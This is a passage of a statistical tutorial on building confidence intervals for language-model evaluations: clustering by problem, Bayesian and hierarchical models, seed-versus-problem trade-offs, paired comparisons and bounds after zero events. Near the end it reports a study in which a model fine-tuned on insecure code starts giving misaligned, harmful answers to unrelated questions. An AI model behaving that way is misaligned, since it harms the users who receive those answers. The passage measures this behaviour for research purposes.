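(n p̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

In the ten-problem example, the effective sample size is 13.7, and the second step reduces it to 10.3. The interval is 0.57 ± 0.26, or 0.32 to 0.83. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval, which is closely related to this formula, had coverage of 93.0 percent with the first step alone and 94.7 percent with both.

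The formula always keeps the interval between 0 and 1, but it depends on an estimate of the ICC. If a sample contains no hard problems, the estimated ICC is also too low, so the effective sample size comes out too large. Anglin's results are for an ICC of about 0.1, so they do not show how serious this error would be at 0.6 or 0.7.

### Modelling how success rates vary

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the evaluation. It updates the prior with the results and reports a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model and prior are correct.

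Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model for grouped questions, and it applies equally to seeds grouped by problem. The average success rate θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Each problem's own rate p_i comes from a beta distribution with mean θ, and a parameter d controls how closely the rates cluster around that mean. The ICC in this model is 1/(d + 1), so a small d means that problems differ greatly. The prior for d is a gamma distribution with shape and scale 1, which makes small values the most likely. The calculation is short:

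1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of successes on every problem, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Draw values of θ again from the 10,000, with chances proportional to these products.
4. Drop the lowest and highest 2.5 percent.

To test the method, Bowyer and colleagues chose 100 values of θ at random and generated 200 artificial datasets for each value and sample size. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every size. Intervals based on the clustered standard error had too little coverage for small samples, as did those from methods that ignored the groups.

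This first test favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true values from the same prior as the analysis. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval must contain the true value 95 percent of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The tests in which the prior was wrong are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues drew θ from three other distributions, and then fixed it at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 with 3,000 datasets each. The clustered Bayesian interval stayed close to the right coverage with the other distributions, and the results were much the same with the fixed values.

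The tests with fixed values still drew d from its assumed prior, so they do not show what happens when that prior is wrong. The prior gives the ICC an average of about 0.6 and puts only a 2 percent probability on values below 0.2. This fits repeated runs of agents on GAIA, whose ICCs were mostly between 0.56 and 0.77. It would be a much worse fit for Anglin's texts, which had an ICC of about 0.1. With only a few problems that are almost equally hard, the prior makes the interval too wide.

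The table compares the methods on the example with ten problems, 20 seeds each and a mean of 0.60. The beta-binomial limits come from approximate integration.

| Method | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-clustered bootstrap | 0.34 to 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Cluster t | 0.29 to 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Wilson with adjusted sample size | 0.32 to 0.83 | 0.51 |
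| Beta-binomial | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.45 |

The beta-binomial interval is narrower than the bootstrap interval, so better coverage does not require a wider interval at every score. The t interval has to allow for a badly wrong estimate of the spread from the ten scores. The beta-binomial and Wilson methods use the fact that answers are either right or wrong, which limits how large the spread can be for any given average. They also pull the interval towards one half. They give wider intervals than the bootstrap near 0 or 1, where the bootstrap misses most often.

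### Hierarchical regression and the objection to priors

Hierarchical regression extends the same idea to comparisons. It models the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects:

log-odds = overall level + effect of the model or setting + effect of the problem.

The analysis treats the problem effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation along with the other parameters. When a problem has few runs, its estimated success rate also depends on results from the other problems, which pulls it towards the average. The evaluator can add further levels, such as topics that contain several problems.

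The strongest claim for hierarchical Bayesian regression comes from *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper compares the regression with ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over single items and a cluster bootstrap on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. When the researchers varied the amount of data on the agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially, while the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the change. The researchers provide the models in an open-source package, HiBayES.

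Stability is useful when an evaluation is small, but the fourfold figure does not show that the regression's 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time. An analysis that ignored the data and always returned its prior would be perfectly stable. A bootstrap leaves the sample average unchanged, so its estimate moves when the sample changes. Regression moves less because it pulls extreme results towards the average, and this improves the estimate only if the pull is in the right direction.

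The main objection is that the prior has the most influence when there are few problems. If the ICC is close to 1, each problem is in effect a single success or failure, and a uniform prior on θ counts as much as two extra problems, one solved and one failed. With ten problems, the prior supplies a sixth of the information about the average, and with thirty, a sixteenth. If the model solves nine of ten, the prior lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 10/12, or 0.83.

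The prior on the variation between problems can matter more. If problem effects are normally distributed, ten problems narrow their standard deviation only to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, even with unlimited seeds. Thirty problems narrow it to between 0.8 and 1.3 times. Within that range, the prior largely determines how much weight each value gets, and so how wide the interval is.

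Bowyer and colleagues reply that their priors are broad, so the evaluation's results determine the interval. They note that informative priors can make intervals narrower, but that the benefit depends on information evaluators rarely have. This is a good defence of the uniform prior on θ, but a weaker one of the prior on d, which strongly favours large differences between problems.

The methods without priors also make assumptions. The t interval assumes normal scores, the wild bootstrap assumes symmetric deviations, and the ordinary bootstrap assumes that the sample contains every kind of problem in roughly the right proportion. In the example with rare hard problems, a sample that contains none of them can't show how many exist. A Bayesian interval can allow for them, but only to the extent that the prior does. The advantage of a prior is that an evaluator can change it and rerun the analysis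 to see how much the interval depends on it.

In a regression on the log-odds scale, the overall level describes a typical problem, not the average success rate. If the level is 2 and the problem effects have a standard deviation of 2, the model solves a typical problem 88 percent of the time but averages only about 78 percent over all problems. To estimate the new-problem target, the evaluator has to simulate many problems, convert their log-odds to success rates, and average those rates.

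## Is it better to add seeds or to add problems?

To estimate one model's score on new problems, it is better to add problems than seeds, unless new problems are very expensive. Extra seeds shrink only the run-to-run part of the variance, σ²/(mk), and leave the between-problem part, τ²/m, unchanged. When two models answer the same problems, much of the between-problem variation cancels in the difference between their scores, and extra seeds can remove most of what is left.

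### The floor under a single score

In the example with ten problems and 20 seeds each, τ² was about 0.185 and σ² about 0.074. These estimates imply the following standard errors for other designs.

| Problems | Seeds per problem | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 0.137 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.098 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.071 |
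| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.036 |

With ten problems, going from one seed to 20 lowers the standard error by only 15 percent, and another 200 runs make almost no difference. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard error would be 0.136, the same as with one run on each of 14 problems. Spreading 200 runs over 20 problems instead of ten lowers it to 0.098.

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, with m problems and a fixed total of B runs, the variance is τ²/m + σ²/B. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the runs, so the best plan is to use as many problems as possible. They calculate that if τ² is five times σ², 100 problems with four seeds each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten problems with 40 seeds each. That ratio is higher than any they measured, but the reduction would still be 65 percent if the two variances were equal.

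An experiment on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU also favors adding questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared two plans, one that ran every question three times and one that added questions first. The repeated runs gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error at every budget. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, because the plan that added questions first also varied the prompt wording once it ran out of questions.

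Miller calculates how much extra seeds reduce the variance when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K seeds per problem, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one seed. Two seeds cut it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. In general, the factor is ICC + (1 − ICC)/K. At an ICC of 0.7, which is typical of agents on GAIA, two seeds cut the variance by 15 percent and unlimited seeds would cut it by 30 percent.

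If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can read off the probability it gives to the correct token. This probability is the success rate p_i, so one pass removes all run-to-run variance. This method does not work for models that reason at length before answering.

### When a new problem costs more than a run

The comparison so far treats problems as free, but somebody has to write and check them. Let c_p be the cost of a new problem and c_r the cost of a run. An evaluation then costs m(c_p + k c_r), and its variance is (τ² + σ²/k)/m. Multiplying the two removes m, and the best k is the one that makes the product smallest:

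(τ² + σ²/k)(c_p + k c_r) = τ²c_p + σ²c_r + kτ²c_r + σ²c_p/k.

The first two terms do not depend on k. The third rises with k and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √[(c_p/c_r) × (σ²/τ²)].

In the ten-problem example, σ²/τ² is 0.4. If a problem costs as much as 100 runs, the best k is about 6, but reaching the same precision with any k from 4 to 10 costs at most about 1 percent more. If the problems already exist and cost nothing to use, the formula gives k = 0, which in practice means one seed per problem.

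Each contract in CUAD cost roughly $3,900 to annotate. With the same variances and a cost of $1 per run, the best number of seeds per problem would be about 40, although using ten would raise the total cost of reaching the same precision by only 2 percent. An evaluator who tests 50 models on the same set pays for each problem once but for its runs 50 times. Each problem then costs $78 per model, and the best number of seeds falls to between 5 and 6.

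Sometimes no more problems are available, as when a benchmark is drawn from past exams. Extra seeds are then the only way to improve precision, and they help until most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of problems, which more seeds can't reduce.

Planning also requires some repeated runs, because an evaluator with one run per problem cannot separate τ² from σ². They can still compute a valid standard error for new problems, since the spread of the scores includes both variances, but they need repeated runs to compute an interval for the fixed set.

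Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, study a version of the fixed-set target. They estimate the average result over 880 LiveCodeBench coding tasks, with five planned runs each, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If all five runs agree on every task, one run per task gives the exact average, but one run per task can't show whether they agree. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to bound the error. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. The intervals don't cover new tasks, so the gain does not carry over to them.

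Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. These are the numbers at which their ICC estimates stopped changing, so they don't show how many seeds are needed for a precise score. They may be too high even for estimating the ICC, because the paper's formula doesn't correct for luck. With that correction, GPT-4o's ICC estimates on the hardest GAIA level would have changed less than half as much after the eighth trial.

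### Comparing two models on the same problems

Developers often care less about a model's score than about whether it beats another model. When both have answered the same problems, the analysis takes three steps:

1. Average the seeds for each model on each problem.
2. Subtract one model's average from the other's, which leaves one difference per problem.
3. Compute the standard error from the spread of these differences, or resample whole problems and keep both models' results together.

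The variance of the mean difference has the same form as before:

Var(mean difference) = ω²/m + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(mk).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' run-to-run variances, and ω² is the variance across problems in the true difference between the models' success rates. If model B were exactly 8 points better on every problem, ω² would be zero, however much the problems varied in difficulty.

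Suppose model A is the model from the ten-problem example, and model B also runs 20 times on each problem.

| Problem | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A successes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Model B successes | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 136 |
| Difference in score | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

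Model B is 8 points better on average. The squared deviations of the per-problem differences from their mean of 0.08 add up to 0.106, so the standard error is √(0.106/9/10), or 0.034. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems would give a standard error of 0.187, more than five times as large. With the t factor for ten problems, the paired interval runs from just above zero to 16 points.

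The variance of the differences is 0.106/9, or 0.0118. Random variation between runs accounts for 0.0076 of this, and the remaining 0.0042 is the estimate of ω². The next table uses these estimates to show what seeds contribute.

| Seeds per problem | Standard error of model A's score | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.137 | 0.034 |
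| 40 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Unlimited | 0.136 | 0.020 |

Running twenty seeds per problem reduces the standard error of the difference by almost three-quarters. With one run per problem, the evaluator would need about 132 problems to get the same precision for the difference, but only 14 for the single score.

Even so, 132 runs per model is fewer than 200, so spreading a fixed number of runs over more problems is still better if adding problems takes no extra effort, though by a much smaller margin. If adding a problem takes as much effort as 100 runs, the best number of seeds is about 42 for this comparison, compared with 6 for a single score.

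In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested this trade-off on a paired comparison of two ways to search the web for an answer. One planned all four searches in advance, and the other adjusted later searches based on earlier results. The researchers could repeat the whole series of searches or only the final step, in which the model reads the documents and answers. They compared three designs that each used about 34 million tokens.

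| Questions | Searches per question | Readings per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions gave the most precise comparison, but the design with 446 questions needed more than twice as many search requests as the one with 174. When Ning and colleagues measured efficiency by fees instead of tokens, they could not tell which of those two designs was more efficient. Even the best design did not settle whether adaptive searching was better, because its estimated advantage was 1.66 points with an interval from −0.27 to 3.65, which included zero.

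### How much seeds help in real comparisons

Wang measured both parts of the variance for many model pairs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from randomness in single runs. Enough seeds would therefore cut the total standard error by more than half.

The effect was much larger for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for agents to fix. The runs contributed about six times as much standard error as the choice of problems, and so about 36 times as much variance, as in the invented example. Averaging 36 runs would reduce the total standard error to 24 percent of its original size.

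Wang demonstrated part of this gain by averaging results from five consecutive stages of training. This raised the difference between the two versions from 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence, to 3.5, which is strong evidence and close to the 3.6 expected from the one-sixth ratio.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how pairing and averaging work together. For a model that solves about half of the problems, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant:

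| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

A true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. To reach it 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Miller's planning formula uses 2.8. In an example with 198 questions, raising the number of seeds from one to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates, and the similar models in Wang's data leave less variation between problems than this assumption implies.

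Pairing helps even without repeated runs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Eleven of the 40 still fell short of an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

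Wang cautions that averaging over enough seeds makes even a tiny advantage statistically significant if it is consistent, such as 61 against 60 percent on every question. An evaluator therefore has to decide separately whether a difference is large enough to matter.

The average success rate may also be the wrong measure for how people will use a model. Suppose model A succeeds 60 percent of the time on every question and model B succeeds 90 percent of the time. If users take the most common of many answers, both models can reach 100 percent. Or suppose A succeeds 10 percent of the time on every question, while B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B has the better average, but a user who can check answers and retry would eventually solve every question with A and only half of them with B.

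The measurements are also limited to tests with right and wrong answers, and to models that tend to find the same questions hard. Two very different models could have a much larger ω². Estimating ω² from a few seeds requires the correction for luck. Without it, Wang's estimates from five seeds on MATH500 had a typical error of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled questions. In the ten-problem example, omitting the correction would almost triple the estimate of ω².

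Lowering the temperature can increase the variance between problems, so it does not replace averaging over seeds. In one of Miller's examples, success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero each rate becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between problems rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single answer is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero all of it is between problems, where adding seeds cannot reduce it.

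Two experiments fit this account. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total variation at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the choice of problems accounted for more of it at 0.2. Ning and colleagues found that temperature zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3 to 3.4 percent, while the standard error of their comparison stayed almost the same, at 2.38 points compared with 2.36.

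### How many runs does SWE-bench need?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. It combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The lowest and highest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran each agent once could easily mistake a chance difference of 2 or 3 points for progress.

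Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and it could also change the score. With the same scaffold, one model solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4 percent at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement at the 5 percent significance level:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/Δ)²,

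where s is the standard deviation between an agent's overall scores and Δ is the improvement. At the median s of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

This analysis applies to the fixed-set target. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so s doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. A developer can use it to estimate how many runs would show that one agent is better on these tasks, but not whether it would be better on others.

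For new tasks, the variance still cannot fall below ω²/m. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point improvement requires a standard error of 0.36 points. With 500 tasks, even unlimited runs can achieve this only if the true difference between the agents has a standard deviation across tasks below about 8 points. Wang's measurements suggest that two versions of one model could meet that condition, though agents built on different models may not.

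The run counts are also sensitive to s. For a 1-point improvement, they range from 8 runs when s is 0.7 points, the lowest observed value, to 51 when s is 1.8 points, the highest. Some of that range is probably chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be 45 percent too high or too low. Averaging the variance within each task, as Wang recommends, would give a much steadier estimate of s from the same runs.

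Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used many seeds but only one problem. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Results varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. Reliably separating the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The many runs measured performance on the original data precisely, but only a third of the improvement remained when the researchers scored the finished programs on flights from the following year.

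### When there are only five problems

A two-sided sign-flip test on five problems cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, however many seeds are run. Extra seeds make each problem's difference more precise but do not add sign patterns. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the minimum p-value for m problems is 2/2^m, which is about 0.008 for eight problems.

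Problems on which the models tie do not help either. Models A and B differ on only six of the ten problems, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Because one of the six favours A, the actual p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625, although the t interval just excludes zero. The evidence that B would do better on new problems is therefore borderline.

The calculation is easy to do exactly for small sets. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) checks every pattern for sets of up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 random patterns for a set of 36. An evaluator with only five problems can still use many seeds to show that one model is better on those five.

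## What upper bound does a count of zero support?

If an event occurs in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. In an evaluation with m problems and k seeds per problem, n is the number of problems, m, for the rate on new problems, and the number of answers, m × k, for the rate on the evaluation's own problems. With 30 problems and ten seeds each, the bound is about 10% for new problems and 1% for the 30 in the evaluation.

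This question comes up whenever evaluators count events they hope never to see, such as leaks of private data or harmful answers. The event rate on problem i, written f_i, is the probability that the event occurs on a single run of that problem.

### The bootstrap after zero events

Suppose a model answers 30 problems ten times each, and none of the 300 answers contains the event. The formula for independent answers gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/300), which is zero. Miller's standard error is also zero, because all 30 problem averages are the same. The t factor does not widen the interval, because it multiplies a standard error of zero.

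All four bootstraps fail too. Every value in the data is zero, so every resample averages zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The wild cluster bootstrap gives the same interval because every group of problems averages zero.

Although this interval, taken literally, means that the event cannot happen, a model with an event rate of 5 percent has a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) of answering 30 problems once each without an event. Moon decided before running the AIME evaluation not to treat such an interval as an upper bound, because resampling "cannot create an event that no observed item contains". Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) give the same warning in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. They developed a way to stop language models from reproducing their training text word for word, and they observed no reproduction in several tests.

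The ordinary formula is also unreliable for counts just above zero. Bowyer and colleagues derive the score below which the interval's lower limit becomes negative. For 30 independent answers this score is 11.4 percent, so the interval includes negative rates when there are one, two or three events.

An evaluator who divides one model's event rate by another model's rate of zero has a problem that climate researchers have also faced. To estimate how much greenhouse gases have changed the risk of an extreme weather event, they divide its frequency in simulations of the actual climate by its frequency in simulations without human emissions. If the event never occurs in the simulations without emissions, the estimated ratio is infinite, even when there are good scientific reasons to think the event is possible. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the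 attribution of human influence on severe weather*, found that several established methods work better than the bootstrap, and that some still give a confidence interval when this happens.

### The rule of three

The upper bound comes from asking how high the event rate could be before a run of zeros became implausible. If each of n independent trials has event rate f, the probability of no events is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the exact binomial bound:

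(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The simpler version comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is close to 3/n. A 99% bound uses 4.6 in place of 3, because ln 0.01 is −4.6.

Statisticians had the exact calculation by 1934, when Clopper and Pearson published their binomial intervals. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the approximation widely known among doctors in 1983 with an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In a typical medical case, if 300 patients have taken a new drug and none has had a serious reaction, the rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 1 in 100.

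A finite run of zeros can support the claim that an event's rate is below some small value ε, but not that the rate is zero. This is the central point of *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026). Evaluators can also use the calculation of the bound to plan the number of trials. An upper bound of 5 percent requires 59 independent trials with no events, a bound of 1 percent requires 299, and a bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995.

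These numbers apply when the evaluator fixes n in advance. Chang notes that if the results influence when the evaluation stops, the evaluation needs an interval that stays valid at every possible stopping point. Suppose a developer restarts the count after every event and stops at the first run of 59 zeros. A model with an event rate of 5 percent will eventually produce such a run, after about 390 trials on average, so the run provides no evidence that the rate is below 5 percent.

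### Five bounds for 0 out of 30

Different methods give somewhat different bounds for the same result. The table shows them for 30 independent trials with no events.

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | 10.0% |
| Exact binomial, one-sided | 9.5% |
| Exact binomial, two-sided | 11.6% |
| Wilson | 11.4% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 9.2% |

The two exact bounds differ because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. After zero events the lower limit is always zero, so the upper limit is in effect a one-sided 97.5 percent bound. For 998 trials without an event, Zhang and colleagues give upper limits of 0.300 percent one-sided and 0.369 percent two-sided. The same two-sided calculation gives the lower limit for a perfect score, which Moon reports as 88.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 after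 it answered all 30 AIME problems correctly.

An evaluator should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided bound before seeing the results. Someone who reports two-sided intervals when events occur, but switches to the one-sided bound after a zero, gets less coverage than intended. With 30 trials and a true rate just above 9.5 percent, this mixed method covers the true rate only about 93 percent of the time.

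With zero events, the Wilson limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/33.84 here. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one trial without an event, so its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/31). The Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, changes the result more, lowering the bound to about 6 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues' code for a uniform prior cuts 2.5 percent from each end of the posterior distribution. For 0 out of 30, this gives an interval from 0.08 to 11.2 percent, which excludes a rate of zero even though no event occurred. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* avoids this by setting the lower limit to 0 whenever the count is zero.

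All these differences are small compared with the effect of choosing the wrong n.

### New problems: n is the number of problems

For an upper bound on the event rate on new problems, the number of problems is a safe choice of n. The proof holds however event rates vary between problems. The 300 answers in the example are not 300 independent trials for this purpose, because answers to the same problem with different seeds share an event rate.

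Let f̄ be the average event rate over the population of problems. Before looking at the results, pick one seed from each problem, such as the first, and ignore the others. Each problem is a random draw from the population, so the probability that its chosen answer contains the event is f̄. Since the problems are independent, the probability that none of the m chosen answers contains the event is (1 − f̄)^m. A table with no events at all has none in the chosen answers either, so

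P(no events in m × k answers) ≤ (1 − f̄)^m.

If f̄ were above 1 − 0.05^(1/m), the chance of an all-zero table would be less than 5 percent. The exact binomial bound is therefore valid with n = m.

This upper bound ignores nine-tenths of the data, but no smaller one is valid for every pattern of event rates. Suppose the event always occurs on some problems and never on the rest, so that each f_i is 0 or 1. Every later seed then repeats the result of the first, and the probability of an all-zero table is exactly (1 − f̄)^m. A smaller upper bound would fall below the true rate too often in such a population.

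The proof holds even if the seeds on a problem aren't independent of each other, for example if the software returned a saved copy of the first answer ten times.

### The listed problems: n is the number of answers

For the fixed-set target, f_1 to f_m are fixed numbers, and f̄ is now their average. If the seeds are independent given the problem, the probability of an all-zero table is

P(no events in m × k answers) = [(1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_m)]^k.

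The arithmetic–geometric mean inequality gives an upper limit for this product. It states that the geometric mean of several non-negative numbers (the m-th root of their product) is never greater than their ordinary average. The average of the factors 1 − f_i is 1 − f̄, so their product is at most (1 − f̄)^m, and

P(no events in m × k answers) ≤ (1 − f̄)^(mk).

The bound is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/(mk)). For a given average event rate, a table of zeros is most likely when every problem has the same rate. With ten seeds on each of two problems, for example, event rates of 10 and 10 percent give no events 12.2 percent of the time, while rates of 0 and 20 percent give none 10.7 percent of the time. The bound holds however the rates vary across problems, provided the seeds are independent. If nine of the ten seeds are saved copies, each problem has had only one real run, so n is m instead of mk.

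### Thirty problems with ten seeds each

The same table of 300 zeros supports three different bounds, depending on the claim.

| Claim | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average event rate on these 30 problems | 300 | 1.0% |
| Event rate on one of these problems, chosen in advance | 10 | 25.9% |
| Average event rate on new problems | 30 | 9.5% |

The 1 percent bound applies only to the average rate across the 30 problems. The event could still occur in a quarter of the runs on one problem if it is very rare on the other 29.

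The bounds can be far apart in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Before this training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, 50 on each of eight questions. The upper bound on its average rate of misaligned answers is 0.75 percent for these eight questions but 31 percent for new questions, because n is then 8 rather than 400.

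Without other evidence, eight questions can't rule out a rate of 31 percent, however often the model answers them. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference for the same reason. This does not mean that such a rate is likely for an ordinary, well-behaved model.

With more prompts, the upper bound for new prompts can be low enough to establish a reduction. In Nadaf's main experiment, training on bad examples produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time, with an interval from 21.3 to 34.6 percent. When Nadaf suppressed a particular pattern of internal activity throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 prompts. The upper bound for new prompts is 3.5 percent, far below 21.3, so the reduction is clear at either level.

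The bound for these 83 prompts themselves depends on how they are weighted, because they had different numbers of seeds. Nadaf collected 50 answers for each of eight prompts and four for each of the other 75, for a total of 700 answers per trained model. With n = 700, the bound is 0.43 percent, but it applies to an average that gives more weight to prompts with more answers. Nadaf's own rates weight every prompt equally, and the bound for that average is about 0.9 percent, because all the remaining risk could lie on the prompts with only four answers each.

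### What the extra seeds add

Extra seeds don't lower the bound on the average event rate for new problems, but they support a stronger claim. The evaluator can give each problem a single verdict, as PersistBench does, based on whether the event occurred in any of its ten runs. All 30 verdicts are negative and they are independent across problems, so the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the event would occur at least once in ten runs on at most 9.5 percent of new problems. With one seed per problem, the 9.5 percent bound applies only to a single run.

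Running several seeds per problem also lets us bound the share of problems with an event rate of c or more. If the runs are independent, such a problem shows at least one event in k runs with probability at least 1 − (1 − c)^k. The share of these problems in the population is therefore at most 9.5 percent divided by that probability.

| Event rate of the problem | Maximum share of new problems, one seed | Maximum share of new problems, ten seeds |
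|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 95% | 14.6% |
| 20% or more | 48% | 10.6% |
| 50% or more | 19% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

After a count of zero with one seed per problem, the event could still occur a tenth of the time on nearly every problem. Ten seeds per problem rule this out, but the event could still occur often on a small group of problems. Only testing more problems can reduce the possible size of that group. With ten seeds, an average rate of 9.5 percent would require the event to occur on nearly every run of nearly a tenth of all problems.

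### Why zeros cannot reveal the ICC

An all-zero table can't be used to estimate the ICC, because the estimated variances between and within problems are both zero, which makes the ICC 0/0. The table therefore gives no basis for using the ICC to choose an n between 30 and 300 for new problems.

Populations with very different event rates can be about equally likely to produce a count of zero. If every problem has an event rate of 0.2 percent, the ICC is 0, and 300 answers contain no events 55 percent of the time (0.998³⁰⁰). If the event always occurs on 2 percent of problems and never on the others, the ICC is 1, and answers to 30 problems also contain no events 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). The average event rate is ten times as high in the second population, but a count of zero is no evidence for one population over the other.

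An evaluator can use an ICC estimated elsewhere. If the ICC is 0.5, the design effect with ten seeds is 5.5, and the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 5.5 percent.

If the borrowed ICC is correct, this calculation is slightly cautious. The highest average rate compatible with the zeros is 5.0 percent, which occurs when the event happens about half the time on a small share of problems and never on the rest. If the event rates follow a beta distribution with the same ICC, the bound is only 3.4 percent. The bound from the effective sample size therefore holds even for the worst pattern, but the exact bound depends on the distribution of event rates as well as the ICC.

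The borrowed ICC may not apply, because the values for agents on GAIA describe how consistently a model solves ordinary tasks. A rare failure may have a quite different pattern. For instance, one unusual phrase might trigger it every time. A similar model that does show the failure is a better source for the ICC. In Nadaf's experiment, the model trained without the suppression gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 prompts, and its rate of misaligned answers varied from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. But even that pattern may not apply to a model trained differently.

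A Bayesian analysis also needs outside information about how much problems differ, because the zeros do little to test the model's prior on this. For 30 problems with ten seeds each and no events, the beta-binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues gives a 95% upper bound of about 6%, computed by approximate integration.

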